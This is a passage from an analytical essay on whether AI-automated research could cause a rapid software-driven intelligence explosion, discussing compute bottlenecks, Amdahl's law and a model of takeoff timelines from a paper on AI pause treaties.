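| 1,000 times as many | 1,000 | 63 | 2.0 |

In the middle column, researchers can always make up for missing compute, for example by planning experiments more carefully or stopping bad ones early. In the last column they can't, so experiments take as long as they did before and research never goes more than twice as fast. With *b* above zero, an explosion driven by software alone is then impossible. Today's data hardly distinguish the two cases, because laboratories have never had a hundred times as many researchers per chip. A guess about what researchers would do with a tenth of their compute is weak evidence about what would happen at that ratio.

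Better algorithms may loosen the constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory's methods become ten times as efficient, it can run ten times as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. This helps only if small experiments are informative. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most past efficiency gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. Small tests would have underestimated both. If the best future ideas are similar, researchers will need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and the compute required for those doesn't fall as the frontier advances.

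Commenters on Harris's summary argued more generally that AI progress can get around bottlenecks. One said that the inputs to AI can replace one another, so a laboratory short of data can develop methods that need less of it, or use compute to produce more. Another said that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks, and that bottlenecks didn't prevent superhuman play at chess and Go. These are good reasons to doubt that any one shortage will stop progress permanently. They are weaker evidence that progress will be fast, because chess programs took decades to become superhuman.

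Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. By Amdahl's law, research can speed up a thousandfold only if machines do at least 99.9% of the work. For research to keep accelerating, the share that still needs people or waiting time has to keep shrinking by large factors, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper about treaties to pause AI, models how these forces combine between the automation of coding and the arrival of systems that surpass human experts in every field. In the model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute devoted to it, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, and the improving systems make research ten times as productive by the end of the period. Under these assumptions,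 the period lasts 18 months, with 15 months spent on the first half of the capability scale and only three on the second.

Changing the model's assumptions shows how much each contributes. With a fixed amount of compute, the period would last about 32 months. If compute kept growing but better systems didn't speed up research, it would last 30 months, and with neither effect it would last almost seven years. If returns to compute were far worse than Gan assumes, with the pace of research following the fourth root of compute, the period would lengthen only from 18 months to 22 or 23, as long as research started at the same speed. The model shows that very slow returns to compute needn't delay progress much when something else is driving it. It isn't evidence that any of this will happen, because its numbers are assumptions, several of them taken from a published scenario.

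The results of Gan's model depend heavily on the productivity of research with AI, which developers can measure. They need to measure the speed of research as a whole. If an assistant makes programmers ten times as fast and programming takes up 40% of a project's time, the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

The speed-up from AI also has to keep growing. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, so that *b* is 0.36, each further tenfold improvement has to make AI-assisted research 2.3 times as fast as before to keep progress from slowing. If they have been improving threefold a year, each tenfold improvement has to make research 5.8 times as fast. Suppose a developer's algorithms improved tenfold in a year, and its researchers went from working 1.5 times as fast with AI to working twice as fast. The AI would be an impressive product, but research would have sped up only about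 1.3-fold, well below the 2.3-fold needed to keep progress from slowing.
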